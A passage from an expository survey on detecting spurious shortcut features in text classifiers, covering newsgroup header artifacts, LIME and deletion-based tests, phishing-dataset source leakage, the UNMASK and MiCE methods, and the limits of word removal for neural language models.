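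"Buffalo" seems to come from two sources. In explanations for a hockey post, it appears with "sabr" and "team" and surely refers to the Buffalo Sabres. In explanations for a misclassified post about IBM hardware, it appears with "cc" and "ubvmsb", which look like parts of an address at the University at Buffalo. It is reasonable for a classifier of recreational posts to associate "buffalo" with hockey, but a bag of words can't distinguish the team from the university. The error may therefore come from how the software represents text rather than from a spurious feature of the training posts. The explanation looks much the same in either case, so telling them apart requires reading the post.

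### Atheism and Christianity

Ribeiro and colleagues trained an RBF support vector machine to tell alt.atheism from soc.religion.christian. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but a LIME explanation of one of its predictions showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re".

The standard training set has 480 atheism posts and 599 Christianity posts, so the share of posts with "Posting" that *LIME* reports corresponds to about 231 atheism posts (48%) and two Christianity posts (0.3%). A program that labeled posts with "Posting" as atheism and all others as Christianity would be right on 77% of the training posts and about 74% of the test posts. Always choosing Christianity would give 56% accuracy on the test posts.

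The rest of the classifier's 94% must come partly from real topic words and partly from other traces of who wrote the posts and where. ELI5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial for a Python library that displays what models have learned, suggests what these traces are. Its logistic regression model sorts posts into four groups with 89.1% accuracy on the test set. The words below have some of the largest positive weights for each group.

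| Group | Words about the topic | Words from names and addresses |
|---|---|---|
| alt.atheism | atheism, believing | mathew, keith, okcforum, psuvm, psu |
| soc.religion.christian | church, christians, christ, christian | rutgers, clh |
| sci.med | doctor, disease, treatment, health | pitt |
| comp.graphics | graphics, images, software, 3d | none |

"Mathew" has the heaviest weight for atheism, ahead of "atheism" itself. The same word caused the cryptography post to be classified as alt in the appendix of Martens and Provost, whose models were of a different type and had a different task. "Keith" also recurs, among the ten most informative words for atheism in a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word frequencies, in scikit-learn's older manual page. Several kinds of model therefore gave weight to the same people's names. The graphics group had no such words near the top, perhaps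 because its vocabulary is distinctive enough without them.

For Christianity, the ELI5 model gives strong negative weights to "host", "nntp" and "posting". Moderation probably explains these weights and the one on "rutgers". A moderator at Rutgers University approved each message to soc.religion.christian before it appeared, and message identifiers in the group end in athos.rutgers.edu. If every message entered the network through the moderator's computer, few would carry the "NNTP-Posting-Host" line, which names the original sender's computer. The three words would then distinguish a moderated group from an unmoderated one, regardless of the writers' religious views.

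Ribeiro and colleagues note that even without the headers, their classifier uses the names of people who posted often.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, used the same two groups to study a naive Bayes classifier that scored 90.7% on test posts. They ran LIME 100 times on a single post and recorded the six words it selected each time. The selection changed from run to run, and many of the most frequently selected words were uninformative. A strange word in one LIME explanation is therefore weak evidence by itself, because it could result from the random sample of deletions rather than from the classifier.

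Zhang and colleagues did the same for posts about electronics and cryptography, recording three words per run. For one post, LIME consistently chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". They judged these words relevant, which made the model seem very credible. But Netcom was an internet provider, and "sternlight" appears to be the surname of a regular in the cryptography group. As with "ico", people looking for uninformative words accepted parts of someone's name and address as sensible evidence. Even when the computation is correct, a person who doesn't know where the words came from can miss the fault.

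### Deleting "Posting" and "Host"

A more direct test is to delete the suspicious words and classify the post again. In one example, a random forest of 500 trees correctly classified an atheism post from the test set, giving it a probability of 0.414 for Christianity and therefore 0.586 for atheism. The six words in LIME's explanation were "Posting", "Host", "NNTP", "edu", "have" and "There", and the four with the largest attributions can all come from the header.

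LIME's attributions for "Posting" and "Host" add up to 0.29, so deleting both words should raise the probability of Christianity from 0.41 to about 0.70. It actually rose to 0.684, which is above 0.5, so the predicted class changed from atheism to Christianity. The forest had been right about this post for the wrong reasons, because everything the author wrote about religion was still there and wasn't enough to keep the correct answer.

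The pair is minimal if the forest still predicts "atheism" when only "Posting" is removed and when only "Host" is removed, which takes two more runs to check.

There is reason to doubt this. The table adds each word's attribution to the original 0.414 to predict the result of removing only that word.

| Word deleted | Attribution toward atheism | Predicted probability of Christianity |
|---|---|---|
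| Posting | 0.157 | 0.571 |
| Host | 0.132 | 0.546 |
| NNTP | 0.097 | 0.511 |
| edu | 0.051 | 0.465 |

By this estimate, deleting either "Posting" or "Host" alone would change the class, so the pair would be a larger explanation than necessary. The figure for "NNTP" is too close to 0.5 to tell whether deleting it would be enough, since LIME's prediction for the pair was off by 0.02. But these predictions come from a linear approximation, and a forest isn't linear. Its trees may use "Host" as a substitute for "Posting", in which case deleting only one of them would change the prediction very little. SEDC would have settled this, because it starts by deleting each word on its own. That step would also show whether any other single word is enough.

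The test removed the two words by setting their tf-idf values to zero and left the other values unchanged. Deleting the words from the text would have made the remaining values slightly larger, because the software that computes tf-idf normally scales each post's values so that their squares add up to one. A decision tree compares these values with fixed cut-offs, so a small change can send a post down a different branch. The difference would probably not change the predicted class when the result is as far from 0.5 as 0.684, but it might in the single-word runs.

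A single post also doesn't show how common the problem is. *LIME* has a similar example from a 500-tree forest with 92.4% test accuracy, in which the probability of atheism starts at 0.57 and should fall to about 0.31 without "Host" and "NNTP". Both predictions were close to the threshold, so small changes were enough to reverse them. A post that the forest classified as atheism with a probability of 0.95 would presumably need more deletions, and its topic words might be enough to keep it in that class. About 43% of the atheism posts in the test set contain "Posting", so the word's presence can't explain correct classifications of the other 57%.

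### A test on web pages

Deleting a word shows whether a model relies on it. To test whether this reliance makes the model worse on other text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity from the web directory DMOZ and human-compiled lists. These pages have no Usenet headers, and their writers are mostly not the people who posted on Usenet in 1993. The researchers then compared two support vector machines on these pages, one trained on the original posts and the other on a "cleaned" version from which they had manually removed many of the words they thought would not generalize.

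| Training data | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would take the original model, which does worse on web pages. People who saw explanations of both models' predictions mostly chose the cleaned model. Half the pages belong to each class, so guessing would give 50%, and the original model was only 7.3 points better than that. The cleaned model was 11.7 points more accurate than the original, getting about 190 more of the 1,638 pages right. With that many pages, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1.2 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

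Because the two models used the same learning method on the same posts, the removed words are the obvious cause of the difference. As a group, they raised accuracy inside the collection by 5.4 points and lowered it on the web pages by 11.7 points. This comparison is stronger evidence than odd-looking explanations because it doesn't depend on opinions about which words should matter.

This result is evidence about the removed words as a group, not about "Posting" in particular. The researchers removed names, addresses and header fields together, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage each kind caused. Training separate models, each without one kind of word, could show that. The result also doesn't validate minimal sets as a way of finding the words, since the researchers cleaned the data by hand and used LIME for the example that exposed the problem.

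The cleaned model still lost 19.6 points between the posts and the web pages. Spurious words that the cleaning missed could account for some of this loss, but the four figures don't show how much, if any. A church's home page also differs from an argument on Usenet in length, tone and vocabulary, so even a model that had learned only sensible words from the arguments would probably lose accuracy.

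They also don't show which pages the original model got wrong. If it treated the absence of header words as a sign of Christianity, like the invented rule that looks only for "Posting", most of its errors should be atheism pages that it labeled Christian. In the extreme case where it labeled every Christianity page correctly, an overall accuracy of 57.3% would mean that it labeled only about 15% of the atheism pages correctly. Separate accuracies for the two classes would show whether this happened.

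## How can a suspicious word be confirmed as a shortcut?

An explanation that contains "unm" or "host" is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the classifier has a shortcut. The word may be good evidence that the reader hadn't thought of, the document may be mislabeled, or the word may have got its weight by chance. A developer who removes every odd word from the vocabulary will remove some useful ones and leave other problems in place.

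### What else can put a strange word in an explanation

"Welcome" was among the ten most heavily weighted words in the linear model that Martens and Provost trained to identify adult web pages, which made sense once they thought of the entry pages of adult sites. The seemingly random "usc", also among the ten, probably stands for United States Code, the federal law that American adult sites cite in a notice about performers' ages. Even a legitimate cue can contribute to a mistake. The model wrongly classified a page about investment funds as adult, and the explanation includes "welcome" along with "searches", "jpg", "investments", "index", "fund" and "domain".

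Sometimes the human label is wrong. Martens and Provost list three pages that count as errors because they were labeled "non-adult". The explanation for one of them has 35 words, including "porn", "nudity", "explicit" and "hardcore", and Martens and Provost conclude that the label seems wrong. The labels came from several sources, including Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people are paid to do small tasks. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) reports high rates of wrong labels in public email collections. A wrong label does more damage in the training set than in the test set, because the algorithm learns to associate the document's ordinary words with the wrong class.

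Rare words are the most likely to look predictive by chance. In a collection with two classes of equal size, a word that occurs in five documents has a 1 in 16 chance of occurring in only one class, even if it is unrelated to both. Among 10,000 such words, about 625 would look like perfect predictors.

When an explanation makes no sense, Martens and Provost suggest looking at the most similar training documents of the same class, using a similarity measure close to the one the learning method uses. For the page about investment funds, the most similar page was labeled adult and contained 44 of the fund page's 57 distinct words, including "mutual", "funds", "sponsored" and "listings". They think it was probably a list of links. The labelers may have missed something on the site, the adult content may have been in the images, or the label may have been wrong. The similar page shows where the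 model's mistake may have come from, but someone still has to visit the site to find out which of these is true.

Another possibility, which Martens and Provost don't discuss, is that the model learned to treat parked domains as adult pages. Parked domains are unused web addresses that show only advertisements, and "searches", "domain", "sponsored" and "listings" are typical of them. An explanation for a page that really was adult contains "searches", "domain" and "appraisal" next to "lesbian" and "adult". The model may have learned this shortcut if many of the parked domains in the training set had adult names. It would then misclassify parked pages about funds or airlines, which is what the explanations seem to show. Counting the parked pages in each class of the training set would test this guess.

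### Would the word still go with the label?

A word is spurious if documents containing it have the label at a clearly different rate where the model will be used than in the training data. Developers can rarely measure this in advance, because they have few labeled documents from the new setting, but they can ask how the word got into the document. If the author wrote it because of the subject, it will probably be associated with the label elsewhere too. If a server, a collector or a labeling procedure put it there, the association will last only as long as that process stays in use.

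By this criterion, "welcome" is legitimate as long as adult sites use it to greet visitors. "Mathew" helps sort new messages to alt.atheism while that person keeps writing there, but it doesn't help with text from other sources.

### Headers in spam and phishing filters

Spam filters are a harder case than newsgroups, because an email's header can be real evidence. It records the route the message took, which is closely related to whether the message is fraudulent. The review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) cites experiments in which filters trained only on headers did at least as well as filters trained on the body.

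*PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of phishing, which is email that tricks people into giving away passwords or money. The sender poses as the IT desk of a firm called HarborView, but the sender's address and the link both use another domain. This mismatch should remain good evidence in new mail, since the attacker wants the victim to trust one organization and send the password to another. The paper also separates the parts of a message that an attacker controls, such as the subject, the display name and the Reply-To field, from those an attacker can't change, such as the Received lines added by mail servers.

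Yet the same Received lines can reveal which archive a message came from. *SOK* (2019), a survey of phishing research, prints the header of a 2007 message that posed as one from a bank. Its Received lines name the servers mail1.monkey.org, mail2.monkey.org and funky.monkey.org, and the recipient is jose@monkey.org. Researchers have long downloaded phishing mail from a page on that site. *Anomaly Detection in Emails using Machine Learning and Header Information* (2022) took 1,288 phishing messages from there and about 75,000 spam and ordinary messages from a separate collection. A filter trained to separate the phishing in one archive from the ordinary mail in the other could do very well by looking for "monkey", but in use it would miss phishing sent to anybody else.

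Newer collections have similar marks. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) starts from 3.8 million messages reported by members of an industry group. Reporting a message adds metadata to it, which the researchers removed to protect privacy. A filter trained on the messages with that metadata left in could have learned to recognize reported messages.

The risk is greatest when each class comes from different archives, as it largely does in the data of Shang and colleagues. They used 14,571 malicious and 14,571 harmless messages. The Enron archive, which holds mail from an American energy company, supplied 11,419 of the harmless ones. Two phishing archives supplied 12,711 of the malicious ones, and the rest of both classes came from a fourth source. A program that recognized only the source, and labeled everything from the fourth one harmless, would classify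 93.6% of the messages correctly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious messages caught, would be 0.93. PhishSigma++ scored 0.97. It relies mostly on relations between parts of a message, so it may well have learned something better than the source, but a score on held-out messages from the same four sources can't confirm that.

Holding out a whole archive is a better test. Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026), in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*, merged six archives, two of them entirely malicious. A logistic regression model based on words, with no headers, reached 98.5% accuracy on a random split. They didn't test this model on a held-out archive, but they did test simpler models that measure how often a message uses words from categories such as urgency, trust and greed. The main version of these simpler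 models caught 86% of malicious messages on the random split. When it was trained on five archives and tested on the sixth, the Nazario archive, which contains only phishing, it caught 29%.

Their study also shows why suspicions need testing. Three categories had unusually large weights, including technical discussion, which occurred almost only in legitimate mail. Hamid and colleagues suspected that these categories reflected the archives, so they trained a second model without them. They compared the models by the probability that a random malicious message scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. They tested each model on archives it hadn't seen, and both averaged 0.71 across the four archives that contain both classes. On one of these, removing the suspected categories lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.62.

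Even a clear drop in accuracy on new data doesn't show what caused it. According to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), classifiers trained on old archives lost up to 40 percentage points on phishing mail written by language models. The newer messages differ in style, in subject and in how they were produced, so reliance on marks specific to the old archives may account for much of the loss or very little.

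### From one explanation to a claim about the model

A developer who suspects "Posting" can begin by finding explanations for several hundred documents and counting how often each word appears in the explanations. When Martens and Provost did this for web pages, "adult", "age" and "enter" were among the most frequent words. So was "are", presumably because of warnings like "you are over 18". A word that appears in only one of several hundred explanations may explain a single error but won't have much effect on the model as a whole.

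Next comes the word's frequency in each class of the training data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test for whether a word goes with a label more often than chance would allow:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. About 231 of the 233 training posts with "Posting" are about atheism, against 44.5% of all the training posts, so z is about 17. A word found in only five posts, all of them about atheism, would get 2.5. Someone who tests 28,000 words at once should demand a z of about 5 to keep the chance of even one false alarm below 1%. "Posting" passes easily, and the five-post word doesn't.

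Even if a word reveals a lot about the label, the model may not use it, for instance because the learning algorithm favored common words over rare ones. Mutual information measures how much a word reveals about the label. In the web-page data, the words with the highest mutual information with the adult class were rare strings such as "youtubeid" and "latestwebplayerversion". A list of words ranked by mutual information explained the model's decisions even less well than the list ranked by weight.

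A related check is to train a second model on only the suspicious material, such as the headers. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake news dataset, does this with metadata. If the second model predicts the labels well, the dataset contains a shortcut, but the original model may or may not have learned to use it.

Documents that contain the word but belong to the other class are more informative about the model. If the classifier relies on "Posting", it should misclassify Christianity posts that contain the word more often than those that don't. The test set has only two Christianity posts with the word, but the developer can make more by pasting an NNTP-Posting-Host line into others, then count how many of them the model now classifies as atheism. Comparing atheism posts with and without the line is easier, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such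 as which universities the writers belonged to.

The last step is to delete "Posting" from every correctly classified atheism post that contains it, and record how much the score falls and how often the class changes. Deleting an equally common word from the same posts gives a baseline. The share of posts that change class directly estimates how many of these correct answers depend on "Posting". If the classifier can use "Host" and "NNTP" instead, the developer should also delete all three together.

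### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate nearly all of this in *UNMASK*. They tested their program mainly on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each labeled "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it, and "neutral" otherwise. The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, neural language models that they trained further on these pairs.

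UNMASK first shows GPT-4o, a large language model, small batches of training pairs without their labels and asks it for superficial patterns. GPT-4o must write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as a check for "no", "not" or "never" in the second sentence. A second language model checks that the code matches its description. Because the patterns are code, UNMASK can count how often each one occurs in the whole training sample without asking a language model about every pair.

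UNMASK then keeps only patterns that are associated with a label both in one part of the sample and in a part set aside for confirmation. It measures the association with the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label among pairs with the pattern divided by the odds among pairs without it. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and UNMASK requires at least 1.5. On MNLI, checks for broken code and duplicates reduced 625 candidates to 172. From those that also passed the statistical tests, UNMASK selected the ten with the best scores for strength, frequency and precision.

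UNMASK next screens each pattern using pairs whose label disagrees with it. For a pattern associated with contradiction, it takes the pairs that have the pattern but a different label, and checks whether the classifier predicts "contradiction" more often on these than on pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both classifiers.

Finally, UNMASK has GPT-4o rewrite the text to remove the pattern while keeping the label correct. Deleting words, as SEDC does, would often change the correct label here. For example, if the first sentence is "The hotel has a pool" and the second is "The hotel has no pool", deleting "no" removes the contradiction. GPT-4o might instead change the second sentence to "The hotel lacks a pool". The pattern's code then checks that the pattern is gone, and the second language model checks the label. UNMASK counts a pattern as confirmed if the edits lower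 the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same results in all three training runs. The table lists six of the ten.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change in probability | Confirmed on |
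|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 points | both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 points | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 points | both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT |
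| Absolute words of opposite meaning, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 points | neither |

The changes in the table seem to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below 3 points for the patterns that UNMASK confirmed only on BERT.

The fourth pattern is the clearest evidence that an association in the data doesn't show that the model uses it. Both classifiers learned from the same pairs, and UNMASK tested them on the same edits. BERT's probability fell significantly, while RoBERTa's hardly changed (p = 0.91).

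Ravuru and Srivastava draw the same lesson from the last pattern, which has the strongest association of all and wasn't confirmed on either model, though their case is weaker here. The pattern's average drop of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 points for negation, which they did confirm, but they had only 27 edited pairs for it, compared with 421 for negation. By their own calculation, a test this small had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so BERT may well rely on the pattern.

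The results also depend on whether the edits preserve the label. A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from a collection of online comments. The label was still correct in 94, and the pattern was gone in 98. On MNLI alone, the label was still correct in 45 of 50, and the five failures were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely". Such failures matter because the measured effects are modest. If one edit in ten removed the contradiction, and the classifier correctly lowered its probability by 80 points each time, the average would fall by 8 points even if the classifier used no shortcut. The actual failures were much milder than that, and RoBERTa's lack of response to the fourth pattern suggests that bad edits alone aren't producing large effects.

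On the online comments labeled for toxicity, UNMASK confirmed all ten patterns on both models when it removed patterns that occurred together. Six of the ten involve words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations, which are well-known sources of false alarms. But the largest effect, about 67 points on BERT, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which most people would consider a good reason to call a comment toxic. UNMASK can confirm that a model relies on a pattern, but not that the pattern is spurious.

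On film reviews, by contrast, UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it tested on BERT. The average change was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB, the two collections of reviews. UNMASK had found 20 patterns in these collections but had too few examples to test the other seven. The patterns were lists of words such as "terrible" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the opinion that the label records. BERT may still use the word "terrible", however. The edits had to preserve the meaning, so a review that lost "terrible" would still have sounded negative in other words. The edits therefore test whether the classifier needs a particular wording. Deleting the word outright, as SEDC does, could change the class of the same review, because it tests whether the classifier needs the information that the word carries.

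UNMASK can find only patterns that can be expressed in a line of code, so it misses things like an author's style. When a text contains several patterns, UNMASK usually removes them together, so the measured change may overstate the effect of any one of them.

### Is every correlation with a single word suspect?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, which would include those for "terrible" and "excellent". Their example is "amazing" in film reviews, which often accompanies praise but can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that exactly half of the texts containing "amazing" should be positive.

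Real collections deviate from this ideal, and Gardner and colleagues model the deviation as a biased choice of examples. Suppose a person draws texts from an ideal source but rejects a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". For every positive text with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share becomes 1 / (2 − r), or two thirds when r = 0.5. Collecting more texts the same way doesn't bring the share back to one half, and it makes smaller biases statistically detectable.

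They also show that models pick up these correlations. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI, they chose the 50 words most strongly associated with each label and the 50 most weakly associated. They then gave a trained classifier each word on its own. The strongly associated words raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the others did. As they acknowledge, a single word is a very unnatural input, and the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

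Sentiment words are a good test of the argument. In the IMDB sample that UNMASK used, 83% of the reviews with "amazing", "astonishing" or "astonished" were positive. The biased-choice model would produce that figure only if someone had rejected about 80% of the negative reviews containing these words, and nobody did. People who like a film use such words more often, and they will keep doing so in new reviews. The correlation therefore satisfies the deployment criterion if the goal is to sort film reviews, even though a classifier that looked only for these words would misclassify about one in six of the reviews that contain them.

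Gardner and colleagues concede most of this. They write that exploiting the correlation is useful for classifying reviews and is a distraction only if the goal is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their rule suits benchmarks meant to measure understanding, such as MNLI, where a negation word shouldn't reveal the answer.

This rule is much less useful for sorting documents by topic. "Atheism" and "Posting" both occur more often in one newsgroup than in the other, so the rule would flag both as shortcuts, even though only "Atheism" relates to the topic.

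## Does removing words still work for neural networks and language models?

When SEDC deletes a word from a bag of words, the result still looks like an ordinary document, since most documents lack most words. But BERT, RoBERTa and other neural language models use word order and learn from whole sentences. If deleting a word changes such a model's answer, the model may have relied on that word, or it may have reacted to a broken sentence unlike those in its training data.

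### Deleting, masking and replacing

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a neural classifier relied on "Atheists" in the last sentence of Jane Doe's post.

| Method | Result | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | keep their promises too. | The statement turns into a command |
| Mask it | ____ keep their promises too. | The text has a gap, which real posts don't have |
| Put in a neutral word | People keep their promises too. | "Too" no longer makes sense |
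| Put in a word from the other class | Christians keep their promises too. | The text has new evidence for Christianity |

Masking means putting a special marker where the word was. BERT originally learned language by guessing words hidden behind such markers, so the marker isn't new to it. But developers usually train the classifier on complete texts, so it never learns which class to choose when a word is hidden. The last replacement, "Christians", reads best but is the hardest to interpret. If the class changes, "Christians" may have caused this on its own, whether or not the classifier had used "Atheists".

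Headers are an easier case. Deleting only "Posting" from "NNTP-Posting-Host" leaves a field name that real posts don't contain, but deleting the whole line leaves an ordinary post, since about half of the atheism posts in the training set don't contain "Posting". Deletion therefore still works with a neural classifier when the suspicious words form a block that real documents often lack. It is much less reliable for words in the middle of a sentence.

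### Erasing words from early neural networks

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky used deletion on pre-BERT networks that take word order into account. They trained three networks on sentences from film reviews and measured a word's importance as the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label when they erased the word. The average importance of "greatest" was 9.5 for the most accurate network and 0.7 for the least accurate.

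Some words had negative importance, meaning that the network did better without them, and these words help explain its errors. One favorable review advised readers to "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and erasing "skip" made the correct label more likely.

Li and colleagues also looked for the fewest words whose removal changes the class, the same problem that SEDC solves. They trained a second network to keep or delete each word in a hotel review. If deleting the set of words D changed the class, the network received a reward of 1/|D|, which is 0.25 for four words and 0.1 for ten. Otherwise it received no reward. A penalty for switching between keeping and deleting within a sentence encouraged the network to keep or delete whole phrases.

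In the printed examples, the method mostly picks out sensible phrases about the rooms, the service or the price. But there are no figures for how often it succeeded or how small the sets of words were. Li and colleagues chose to delete words because they thought changing the numbers inside the network might damage the text, but they didn't consider that deleting words damages it too.

### Confident answers to nonsense

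*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural models can behave strangely on text with words removed. Its method, input reduction, is the reverse of SEDC. It repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model's confidence, for as long as the answer stays the same. One would expect the remaining words to justify the answer.

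They tried this on answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about a picture (VQA), and SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that Gardner and colleagues also used. One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" According to the paragraph, he spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

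Such results were typical. The average question or sentence shrank to about two words, and the model's confidence fell only slightly or even rose. Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The first column of numbers shows the average length after reduction.

| Task | Words left | Human score, full text | Human score, reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|
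| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment pairs | 1.5 for all of SNLI | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

When people had to choose between a reduced text and one of the same length made by deleting words at random, they split almost evenly on most of the tasks.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure when its input makes no sense, so its confidence on a leftover word like "did" means little. This is a problem for any method that deletes words and measures how the model's confidence changes.

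But some remnants may be real shortcuts. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI sentences to a second model with a different design, and it chose the same one of three labels 81.3% of the time. More likely than not, both models had learned the same associations between single words and labels from the same data, because arbitrary reactions to broken text should match less often. Feng and colleagues also mention that a model can learn to predict SNLI labels without seeing the first sentence of the pair.

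Another of their examples shows that an odd explanation can be accurate. The question was where the Broncos, a football team, had practiced for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named the practice grounds of both teams. Input reduction removed "Broncos" first. A person can't answer without that word, but the model could, so an explanation that left it out would accurately reflect how little the model used it.

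### How much of the effect is damage?

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) concede that if a trained model's confidence drops when someone removes a word, the removal caused the drop. But they object that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data. On text unlike anything in that data, the output depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers the network started from. Two networks trained on the same posts could then give different explanations even if they had learned the same things.

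One study compared five ways of removing words, using BERT and RoBERTa models trained on SNLI and on the film reviews in SST-2. It used ten copies of each model for each dataset, trained from different random starting points, and measured their accuracy after removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Every method removed the same words, so differences in accuracy should come from the method rather than from the lost information.

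The two best methods were masking the removed words and making the network ignore their positions. Deleting the words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 4.7 points more than ignoring their positions did. For BERT, setting the removed words' internal numbers to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than masking. The method that produces the most natural text was often the worst. It uses a language model to suggest words for the gaps and averages the classifier's predictions over the suggestions. Its accuracy was regularly more than ten points below that of the best method. Accuracy may be an unfair measure here, because a suggested word can change the meaning of a review, and a prediction that matches the new meaning is then counted as wrong.

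Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train models on damaged text too. They add a copy of each training text with only 5% to 50% of its words left, and give it the original label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six collections, but raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly erased the differences between the ways of removing words.

Comparing the ordinary and retrained models also gives some idea of how much of a measured effect can come from unfamiliar text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the words picked by the best search method lowered the ordinary model's confidence by an average of 73 points and the retrained model's by 48. On SNLI, the average drops were 88 and 86 points. The size of the distortion seems to depend on the task, so no fixed correction would work for every task. The comparison is also indirect,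 because the retrained model may rely on different words than the ordinary one.

Feng and colleagues had tried nearly the opposite remedy. They trained their models further to be as uncertain as possible on the reduced texts. This lengthened the average SQuAD remnant from 2.3 to 5.0 words and raised people's scores on the remnants from 31.7 to 51.6, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Hase and colleagues' remedy has a possible drawback for someone looking for shortcuts, because training a model to predict "contradiction" from a stray word or two rewards it for learning which single words go with that label. The model may therefore pick up shortcuts that the original didn't have.

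### MiCE: rewriting instead of deleting

If removing words leaves broken text, one can instead edit the text into different but fluent text. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) does this with two models. The predictor is the classifier to be explained, here a version of RoBERTa. The editor is T5, a language model that can fill gaps of any length.

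In the first stage, the editor learns what text of each class looks like.

1. Take a training text and its label. The label can be the correct one or the predictor's own answer.
2. For each word, calculate how strongly the predictor's score for that label reacts to a slight change in the numbers that represent the word.
3. Mask the words with the strongest reactions, between 20% and 55% of the text.
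4. Put the label in front of the masked text and train the editor to restore the missing words.

In the second stage, MiCE uses the editor to change the predictor's answer.

1. Mask the most influential words of the text as before, but put a different label in front. Ross and colleagues use the predictor's second choice.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. Run the predictor on each result. If one of them gets the new label, the search has succeeded.
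4. Repeat with larger or smaller shares of the text masked, up to 55%, to find a small share that is enough.
5. If nothing has worked, keep the three most promising versions and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

MiCE was tested on IMDB film reviews, 20 Newsgroups with six broad classes, and RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short texts.

| Collection | Predictor's accuracy | Edits that changed the answer | Average size of the edit |
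|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.9% | 100% | 17.3% of words |
| 20 Newsgroups | 85.3% | 99.2% | 26.1% of words |
| RACE | 84% | 91.5% | 33.1% of words |

The first stage, training the editor, mainly makes the edits smaller. With an untrained editor, MiCE still changed the answer for 94.1% of newsgroup posts, but it changed 41.8% of the words. Ross and colleagues also report that a language model predicted the edited texts about as well as the originals. This is weak evidence of fluency because the model was T5, which also wrote the edits and should assign high probability to text it generated.

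We probably can't learn anything about headers from the newsgroup test. Ross and colleagues dropped empty posts, and a post with its header can't be empty, so they had most likely removed the headers first.

### Ratings in film reviews

MiCE exposed a fault in the film-review classifier. One review praised the acting and the characters and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed the score to "4/10" and left all the praise in place, and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative.

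To check whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues took the 902 of 5,000 reviews in which MiCE had changed at most 5% of the words. They compared how often MiCE removed or inserted each word with how often the word occurs in reviews generally. These words stood out most.

| Direction of the edit | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
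| Positive to negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

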